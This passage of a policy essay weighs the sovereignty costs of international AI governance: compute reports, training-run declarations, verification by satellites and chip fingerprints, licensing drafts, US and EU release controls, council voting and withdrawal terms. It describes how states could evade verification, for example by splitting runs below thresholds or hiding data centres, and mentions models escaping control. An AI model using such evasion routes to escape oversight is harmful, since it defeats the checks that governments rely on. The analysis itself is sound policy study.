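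The sovereignty cost also depends on which country is reporting. An accurate compute report from China would show Washington how well its export controls are working. Bessent said in November that the Chinese were probably "many years behind" in building their own chips. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. If China declared a run this large, American officials could check Bessent's estimate and look for the loophole. American companies often announce their large data centres to investors, so the same report would reveal less about the United States, apart from any clusters it keeps secret.

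A fixed threshold also encourages counting that keeps an activity below it, as with the 12,700 troops declared for Zapad 2017. A developer could divide the example training run into four stages of about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each below a limit of 10²⁶. The EU and California guard against this by adding up the compute used across a model's training, but a state would still decide for itself which stages belonged to the same model.

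### Why a launch notice costs less

A launch notice reveals little because rivals would see the launch anyway. It mainly gives them the date in advance and some reassurance. Rivals can also see a data centre from space, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. A training-run declaration therefore gives rivals information they might never otherwise get.

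For the same reason, a false declaration is harder to catch. Running all year at 40% of full speed, the cluster in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the declared run accounts for a little over a quarter of that. The operator might use the rest for customers and small experiments, or for two more runs of the same size. A rival that knows the cluster's capacity can work out the most computation the state could have done, but can't prove what the state did with it. Plutonium accounts posed a similar problem in 1946, although the unexplained share was about 2%, compared with more than 70% here.

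Incident alerts, training-run declarations and compute reports don't let an outsider stop anything, and they make a state wait only if the drafters add a waiting period. They differ in the information they expose.

| | Incident alert | Training-run declaration | Compute report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state discloses | That a model has caused or may cause serious harm | That a large run is planned, under way or finished | How much computing power it has, and perhaps where |
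| Before or after the act | After the incident begins | Either | At regular intervals |
| Who most needs it | A government that might suspect an attack | Governments that fear a sudden advance | Governments tracking long-term capacity |
| What silence may mean | No incident, or one that the state hid | No run above the threshold, or a secret one | A missed report, which others will notice |
| Protection for the sender | High for visible incidents | Low | Low |
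| Place on the scale | Near advance notice | Advance notice if sent beforehand, data exchange if sent afterwards | Data exchange |

The last rows suggest that incident alerts will be easier to sustain than training-run declarations. Russia kept sending launch notices, which protect it from mistaken retaliation, after it stopped sending New START data. A training run doesn't look like an attack, so declaring one does little to protect the sender. A state would agree to declare its runs mainly to get the same information from its rival, and it would be tempted to suspend the exchange in a quarrel.

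### Checking a declaration

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting secret training runs and data centres by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers need little or no access to the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need its permission. Location checks and automatic reporting by the chips themselves need hardware rules to be in place first. This order roughly ranks the methods by sovereignty cost, since a state can turn away inspectors but has no say over whether satellites photograph it.

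Remote methods work best for checking buildings. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of large data centres from permits, company announcements and satellite images of cooling equipment. These estimates can test a compute report fairly well where a site is large and public, but they cannot show which model the chips are training.

To learn that, outsiders need evidence from the chips. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the owner would have to show that each fingerprint came from a declared run or a permitted smaller one. Sampling would be effective because large runs need so many chips. A developer needs about 29,000 chips like those in the example to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If they were part of the 100,000-chip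 cluster, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. Under New START, inspecting ten random missiles was much less likely to reveal a few extra warheads.

The sample helps only if inspectors know about the site and the stored fingerprints are genuine. A separate cluster of 29,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days, and the building would be even easier to overlook. Finding a secret site is the harder problem, as it was with enrichment plants in Iran, and would require records of where chips go after they leave the factory.

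Baker and colleagues conclude in a 2025 report that states could eventually verify AI agreements using six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one method would still have to defeat the others. But many of the devices are not ready, so checking a declaration agreed today would depend mostly on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and whatever inspections the parties allowed.

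Inspections would move the declaration up the scale. A state exposes little by sending a rival a FLOP range each quarter, but a great deal by admitting the rival's engineers to its main data centre, even if both steps fulfil the same duty to declare. Monitoring devices that reported only whether the declaration was true could reduce that exposure, much as covers did for warheads inspected under New START.

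Both sides would still have to trust the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A government with such suspicions is unlikely to accept a monitoring device designed by its rival unless its own engineers can take one apart.

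## Where international licensing of AI training falls on the scale

A government that declares a training run, even to inspectors, still decides for itself whether to go ahead, but under international licensing it would need someone else's permission. No state has agreed to this for AI, so drafts are the only basis for judging the sovereignty cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed draft, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

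### A licence for medium runs and a ban on large ones

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") | The developer needs no approval and files no report |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | The state must prevent the run |

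Both thresholds are very low by current standards. The 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run calculated earlier is about 350 times the strict threshold. Its cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the monitored threshold in about four minutes and the strict one in about seven hours. Even a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, just enough to require a notice to the European Commission, would use ten times the compute of the strict threshold.

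For the leading AI companies, the draft is mostly a ban. Licensing applies to medium-sized training runs, which fall below the ban's threshold. The German arms limits of 1954 similarly banned atomic weapons outright and let Germany ask permission for lesser weapons.

Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous. They would rather limit what a model can do, but developers can't reliably predict that before training it. They also wanted a margin for better training methods. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and this restriction would apply to universities as well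 as companies.

Existing models are a problem for any such rule. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the strict threshold, and many were free to download. The draft lets people keep using them but bans further training of any existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP.

### Who could refuse, pause or exempt a run

A state that wants to host a medium-sized training run must give a joint technical body the training code, supervised access to the data, and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the site and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Either side may refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors to respond, so the run can't start if one of them never does.

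Once a training run is under way, the technical body may ask for copies of the model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause on that run or a whole class of runs until it thinks they are safe. It can also make exceptions that allow runs above the strict threshold for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

An Executive Council would supervise the technical body. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

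The two founding members, the United States and China, would have more protection after a training run starts than before. The United States could veto an order to pause an American run, but it could not overrule a Chinese inspector who refused to approve the run. The same would apply to China.

Every other country would be worse off. A French or Indian run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and neither France nor India could veto a pause unless it had joined the council. If the American and Chinese inspectors each independently approved 90% of a country's runs, only 81% would go ahead.

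The draft would also subject states to a lot of outside scrutiny. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days, each state would hand over a register of these clusters, listing their locations and the number and type of chips, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. A state would need approval to move chips, even within its own borders.

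Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips in declared places makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Coe and Vaynman identified this kind of vulnerability as a reason states refuse inspection, but here it is intended. The draft therefore belongs in the corner of the table of exposure and control where states give up the most sovereignty, because outsiders learn a great deal and can also stop the training.

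### A version in which silence means yes

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has another version of the article on training, with the same thresholds but a different procedure. An international agency reviews medium-sized runs, and the state may proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

This is deemed approval, but the deadline is weak because the agency may extend the 30 days as often as it likes by saying that it needs more time. A state can appeal against excessive delay, but the appeal goes to the agency's own director or to the council. A developer paying for idle chips could lose a lot of money while it waits.

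The agency would also keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would receive it. Exceptions would need a two-thirds vote of the council.

A small country would probably prefer this version because it would not have to open its code to two superpowers and wait for both to agree. The United States and China might well prefer the inspectors. Each would have to accept the other's refusals but could also see and refuse the other's training runs.

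### How Scher and colleagues defend the cost

They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

Their main argument is that the alternative is worse. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. A country can't remove the danger by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Waiting for clearer signs of danger might also fail, because once a sufficiently dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

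They argue that their structure gives each side the assurance it needs while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy". The United States and China would run their own checks in parallel and continue all their existing intelligence work. The joint body would handle only what the two could not do separately.

That describes the monitoring fairly, but it fits the final decision less well, because each government would let its main rival refuse any medium-sized run and would give up the largest runs altogether. This may be the smallest loss of sovereignty that would stop superintelligence everywhere, but that matters little to a government that doesn't share the goal. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the heavier ones as political support grows.

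### Leaving the licence with national governments

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much lighter system in which developers would at first only notify their own government of very large training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval from a national regulator, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems.

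Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the strict threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and expects it to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. Under this plan, the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would need permission, but from the developer's own government.

A country without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would give the agency leverage. Few countries could get around this restriction. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each nuclear-related good under international export controls has at least six manufacturers.

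The sovereignty cost therefore depends on where a country gets its chips. The agency would have little power over the United States, which designs the leading ones, and a lot over most importers. American export controls already restrict what China can buy, so a certificate might lift an existing ban, as the procurement channel did for Iran. States have accepted outside approval most readily when it lifted a ban. But the United States restricts chips partly to keep its lead over China, so it might still refuse to allow sales even if China proved its training was safe.

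Belfield's plan requires companies to get prior approval, while their governments face only monitoring, backed by a serious penalty. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

### What governments and the UN have said

Kratsios (2026) stated the American position in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He urged countries not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". In his view, real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, preferably American.

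Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was a little more open at an Atlantic Council event in June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, he called the White House "highly skeptical" of letting supranational bodies govern. But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet settled its approach.

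These statements are weaker evidence about licensing than they seem. Kratsios also criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that can't stop anyone from training a model. An administration that objects to a forum would certainly object to a licensing body, but its objection to the forum can't be about losing the final decision. Part of it is dislike of the UN and of regulation in general. The alert channel with China shows that the administration will accept a modest arrangement with one rival.

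China has been more supportive of international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks at the UN about creating one for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization. China did not offer in either proposal to let outsiders approve its training runs, and the 2023 text called for respect for national sovereignty. Supporting an organization whose powers are still undefined commits a government to very little, so China's view of licensing remains unclear.

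At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

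None of these elements is a licence. Common tests and accident reports would fall near data exchange on the scale, and independent oversight could mean anything from reading reports to inspecting laboratories. Guterres also differs from Scher and colleagues on who should be in charge. Their council would begin with two countries, but he said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", as UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

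### Approval at home in the United States

The American government was taking more control over its own AI companies even as it rejected outside control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with an order on advanced AI.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

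On paper, this is a voluntary form of notice and wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as "stopping short of formal licensing" and notes that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. An earlier version of the measure reportedly had a 90-day notice period.

Events soon made the word "voluntary" harder to believe:

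- **June 12:** The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for every customer.
- **June 26:** The government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. On the same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies, at the government's request.
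- **June 30:** The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.
- **July 8:** Axios reported that OpenAI had a green light for a broad release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's June 12 letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought this too minor to justify a recall. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

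The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on most issues, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It also argues that the treatment of Anthropic became a threat to every other developer. The think tank does not oppose government control of dangerous models, but it wants Congress to define the power and courts to review its use.

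The administration rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

The White House seems to be right about the law in OpenAI's case. No rule required the company to ask, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. A source also told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

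The critics' account better matches what happened in practice. The government approved the companies that took part in OpenAI's preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company that objects in public but still complies probably expects to be worse off if it refuses. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

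Outsiders can't settle the question because the rules are secret. In August, the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

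All these steps concerned the release of a finished model, and none required permission to train one. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also does not restrict open models once developers have released them, or address Chinese laboratories.

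### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a formal version of a power that the American government has so far improvised. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model. If it finds serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict the model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

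A developer that has met its duties may put a model on the European market without waiting for a decision, so this is not prior approval either. The Commission has to act if it wants to stop the sale.

But the EU's 27 members have delegated some authority over AI products to an outside body that can overrule them. France can't veto a Commission decision to withdraw a model made by Mistral, a French company. The United States says it will never delegate such authority.

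The EU's member states had reasons to accept the AI Act that would not carry over to a treaty between the United States and China. Most members have no company that trains models near the leading edge, so they gave up little. They gained influence over American developers that few of them would have had alone, because a company can ignore one small market more easily than the whole of Europe. They were also used to common product rules, and the Act leaves military and national security uses to the members.

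### Who gains authority and who loses it

Governments that once opposed any approval of AI models now practise some form of it, but in terms of sovereignty these cases are not steps towards international licensing. A government that licenses its own companies takes over a decision they used to make, but it would have to give up a decision of its own to submit to an outside licensor.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the act | Effect on governments' authority |
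|---|---|---|
| The order of June 2026 | Nobody, officially | The American government gains information |
| The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The US Commerce Department | The American government gains control, and allies lose access |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission, for sales in Europe | Member states lose some control individually and gain it jointly |
| Belfield's plan | National regulators, under an agency's eye | Governments gain control over companies but must satisfy the agency |
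| The draft by Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors | Every government loses control over its own medium and large runs |

The June restrictions also imposed something like a sovereignty cost on countries that had not signed any agreement. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days because of a decision in Washington. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calling this "another wake-up call". Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, counts 46 countries that are putting public money into their own AI projects.

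That weakens Kratsios's argument that countries protect their sovereignty by adopting American technology. A country that relies on American models already needs American permission, in effect, and it has no vote on the decision, no deadline for an answer and no right of appeal. Such a country might prefer an international licensor with published rules, but the United States and China would not, because they have the most to give up.

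Domestic approval could still make an international agreement easier, because a regulator that tests models and reviews training plans builds up skills and keeps records that foreign inspectors could later check. Belfield's plan relies on this. But domestic approval could also make agreement harder. Officials who have just gained control over the most powerful models may be reluctant to share it, and if the rules are secret, other governments have nothing to inspect.

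### Could the danger make states pay?

States have accepted heavy restrictions when they feared something worse, and many people now fear AI. Guterres has called runaway AI one of three existential threats to the world and warned that isolated pauses nobody can verify will not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

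A simple comparison shows how fear could change a government's mind. It would gain from licensing if

chance of disaster × share of that chance licensing removes × harm from disaster > value of lost training runs + harm from exposure.

In another invented example, a disaster would do the state 10,000 units of harm, the lost runs 500 and the exposure 100. If its leaders put the chance of disaster at 10% and think licensing would remove four-fifths of that risk, they expect licensing to prevent 800 units of harm and cause 600, so they should accept it. If they put the chance at 5%, the expected benefit falls to 400 and they should refuse. They should also refuse if they put the chance at 10% but think hidden data centres would let half the danger through, because the benefit would then be 500.

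The second refusal could come even from a badly frightened government, if it didn't trust the licence to bind its rival. Better ways of checking what chips are doing might therefore win as much support for licensing as more warnings would.

The formula also treats the danger and value of a training run as separate, but they often overlap. Mythos's hacking abilities, which alarmed Washington, are also useful to spies, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use the model against adversaries, according to Chatham House. When the dangerous models are also the most valuable, a licensing body will refuse the models governments most want to keep. For the same reason, shared fear of the atomic bomb was not enough to save the Baruch Plan.

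How leaders see prior approval depends largely on what they fear. If they fear that a rival will use a powerful model against them, they have reason to build their own first, and prior approval looks like disarming on the rival's word. If they fear a model that nobody can control, whoever builds it, they gain much less by winning the race and lose less if a rival refuses them approval. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, and their agreement makes most sense to a government that shares that worry.

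In June 2026 Washington acted mostly on fear of misuse. The administration forced two models off the market ten days after its order ruled out mandatory licensing, so a reluctant government can clearly move very fast when alarmed. But it responded by overriding a company's decisions and cutting off access for US allies. An accident in which a model escaped everyone's control might instead push governments towards a common licence, especially if it harmed the United States and China at once. It might equally lead each country to tighten control over its own companies and suspect the other of causing the accident.

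## Writing an AI rule that states could accept

A government that would never apply for an international licence might still accept a rule about large training runs. Such a rule could cover every run above 10²⁶ FLOP and require the host state to tell the other members which month the run starts and which broad band of FLOP it falls in, while letting the state keep the site and training methods secret. A drafter could then change the rule's sovereignty cost by rewriting only the sentence that sets when the report is due and what must happen before the run begins.

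### One rule in five versions

| Version | Who can stop the run | Delay | Danger it could avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice afterwards: the state reports the run within 30 days of its end | Nobody | None | Rivals overestimating what the state has built |
| 30 days' notice: the state reports the run at least 30 days before it starts | Nobody | None, if the developer plans ahead | Surprise, because other states have time to protect their networks |
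| 90-day wait: the state reports the run, consults any member that asks, and starts no sooner than 90 days later | Nobody | 90 days | A danger that the state will act on once others point it out |
| Deemed approval: the state may start after 60 days unless a council of 15 objects | Ten members, by voting to object | Up to 60 days | A danger that ten governments recognize within 60 days |
| Explicit approval: the state may start only after ten of the 15 vote yes | Six members, by not voting yes | No limit | A danger that only some governments see, or that nobody has yet ruled out |

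Notice given after a training run comes too late for anything that goes wrong during the run. The developer could also have been using the finished model internally for a month before any other government heard of it.

Thirty days' notice is a light burden because a training run of this size takes months to prepare. Missile launch notices stay valid for four days under the 1988 agreement. An AI notice could stay valid for a month to allow for late chip deliveries or a broken cooling system.

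The 90-day wait before a 100-day run nearly doubles the time between being ready to train and having a model. The 1936 naval treaty made governments wait four months before laying a keel, but that was a small share of the years it took to build a battleship. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 90 days would cost about $430 million. The developer can avoid most of that cost by sending the report while the data centre is still under construction, or by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime. The wait is harder to avoid if researchers find a better design and want to start again, so the rule should require a new report only when a run moves into a higher FLOP band.

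During the 90 days, other governments can share test results the developer lacks or put pressure on the host state. Either is more likely to work if the host shares their fear, such as of a model nobody can control, but unlikely to work if they object to an ability the host wants, such as hacking.

None of the five versions can physically stop a run. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report but depends on powerful states to punish anyone. In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia protected Syria from harsher measures in the UN Security Council. A council that refused an American or Chinese run would have the same problem enforcing its decision. In theory, explicit approval could avert more dangers than the other versions,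 but it also gives a government the most reason to disobey.

### Counting votes on a council of 15

Both kinds of approval use a threshold of ten votes out of 15, so any six members can keep the other nine from reaching it. Those six can block a run if ten votes are needed to approve it, but they can protect a run if ten votes are needed to object to it.

Abstentions and missed deadlines count in favour of a run under deemed approval and against it under explicit approval. Suppose the host state has a seat and supports its own run, and each of the other 14 members has a 60% chance of favouring it, 20% of opposing it and 20% of not voting. Explicit approval needs nine of the 14, which the host would get about 49% of the time. Under deemed approval, an objection needs ten of the 14, which opponents would get about once in 22,000 cases. Governments often vote in blocs, which would make a successful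 objection much less rare, but the run would still be far more likely to go ahead under deemed approval.

A rule that bars the host from voting on its own run would matter only under explicit approval. The host would then need the votes of ten of the other 14 members instead of nine, and five opponents could block the run instead of six. Under deemed approval, the host needs the support of five other members whether or not it votes.

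The drafter can undo most of this protection by lowering the number of votes needed to object. If it takes six, six determined opponents can stop a run under either system. But if a single objection is enough, as it usually was in the Iran procurement channel, one member can stop a run under deemed approval, while it still takes six under explicit approval. A government should therefore ask how many members it takes to object before it accepts "deemed approval" as the milder option.

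Drafters should also consider who will sit on the council. The United States could probably find five friendly members on most councils of this size, so an objection rule would pose little risk to it. China would be less sure of finding five. Neither could count on the support of nine other members every time it wanted to train a model, so both would probably refuse a rule that required explicit approval.

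### Certifying regulators instead of runs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. The organization would judge each country's regulator and leave decisions about individual training runs to that regulator. In one version of the standards, a country would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

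Certified countries would enforce certification by refusing to import products that involve AI from uncertified ones, and they could also refuse to sell them chips. The closest model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of any country whose oversight falls short. Other large markets have similar rules, so most countries have a strong reason to pass.

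Certification reduces exposure because a company would show its training code to its own government and not to foreign inspectors, who might take the methods home. Some risk would remain, because the people who write the standards need to know roughly what the best methods can do. For instance, they couldn't choose a sensible FLOP threshold without knowing how capable a model developers can now train with a given amount of compute.

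Trager and colleagues also say that their approach would preserve national sovereignty, because each country could choose how to meet the standards. That is true of individual runs, since no foreigner would vote on them. But the organization would set the standards and decide who had met them, and a country that lost its certificate could lose much of its AI trade at once. In an invented example, a country plans ten runs a year worth 50 each. If it expects a licensing body to refuse 2% of them, its expected loss is 10 a year. If it instead faces a 1% chance each year of losing its certificate, at a cost of 2,000 in trade and chips, its expected loss is 20 a year.

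*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes this kind of enforcement, in which a group punishes a rule-breaker by denying it the benefits of cooperation, without using force. Any country could in theory ignore the AI organization, but one that depended on software exports would have little choice but to comply.

Powerful countries would give something up too, at least in the stricter form of the plan, which certifies a country only if it writes the trade bans into its own law. Enforcement then happens by default, so nobody has to gather the political will to punish a violator, but a government would lose its freedom to decide whom to trade with. If the organization withdrew an American ally's certificate, Washington would have to stop trading with the ally or risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that if an important market left, others might follow and the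 stricter system might collapse.

They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the leaders in nuclear technology. This would reduce the sovereignty cost for the United States and China, and leave countries with small markets and no chip industry to bear most of it. Certification would therefore let states keep more of their secrets, but it would mostly shift the loss of control from individual training runs to the standards, and from strong states to dependent ones.

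It also has a gap that run-by-run approval doesn't. A regulator with good laws and competent staff can still approve a dangerous run by its own country's leading company. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, tries to address a similar problem by checking 11 practical outcomes as well as the laws. It can count prosecutions and seized money, but an AI regulator's first mistake might be its worst, so checking outcomes could come too late.

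### Access to chips as payment

States have accepted prior approval most readily when it gained them something they couldn't otherwise get, and for most countries the obvious offer is advanced AI chips. Belfield notes that these chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't buy one large stock, leave the agreement and stay competitive. Its need for new chips gives it a continuing reason to comply.

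Few governments would need to agree before the offer could start. The companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks these governments would have their own reason to take part, because once they regulated their own developers, they wouldn't want chips sold to a "compute haven" that attracted business by having no rules.

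The offer is weaker if a certificate only makes a country eligible to import chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, since exporters also have other reasons to refuse. A government could rewrite its laws, open its regulator to audits and still get no chips. The advance consent that the United States gave Japan in 1988 is a better model. A chip exporter could promise a certified country a fixed quantity each year and suspend the promise only on stated security grounds.

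Belfield concedes that limiting chips encourages smuggling and home-grown substitutes, and that countries without chip industries may resent a divide like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy many chips and might object. Belfield also thinks an international AI agency would probably begin without China.

Chips are therefore an awkward incentive for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States doesn't need chips from anyone else's scheme, and China wants them from the government least willing to sell them. A notice rule between the two would probably have to offer information instead, with each side reporting its runs because the other does.

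### How a state leaves

A government will accept a stricter rule if it can withdraw when things go badly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works out exit terms for a cap on training compute, assuming that NATO's members and China have joined and some less advanced states have not. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, so Finke expects them to want a way out, and thinks a government without one is more likely to cheat.

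Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a state that has not joined starts to catch up. The state used to lag far behind, but it gets enough chips to reach the cap and starts building a data centre. Members need to be free to exceed the cap by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gives notice when construction starts will be free to exceed the cap by the time it ends.

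This is a sensible way to choose a number, but the number is fragile because it rests on one construction record and on members noticing the work on its first day. If they noticed two months late, the outsider could begin training two months before they were free to respond. However, the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, which would allow a much longer notice period. Governments that tracked chip sales well would also learn of the outsider's plans earlier, and so could wait longer.

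Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required six months, and the Washington naval treaty of 1922 required two years.

The notice period also limits how long a council can delay a training run. Under explicit approval, a state that got no answer could announce its withdrawal and start training four months later. A government might give notice on the day it applied and cancel if the council approved the run. North Korea did something similar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed only one more day of notice.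 An AI agreement should require a state that cancels its notice to serve the full period again if it later decides to withdraw.

A rule that only requires reports can have a much longer notice period for withdrawal, because a state loses little by staying in. The 1988 launch agreement requires 12 months' notice, and neither side seems to have found that a burden.

Finke would also have the cap expire after five years. In that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. With a fixed term, a government knows in advance how much freedom it is giving up and for how long. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the cap to end would spend the last months preparing for a burst of training.

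If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. That would probably be a mistake, because governments also want protection against partners that cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union put an exit clause in their 1972 treaty on missile defences even though no third country came close to either of them.

### Does a cheap rule achieve anything?

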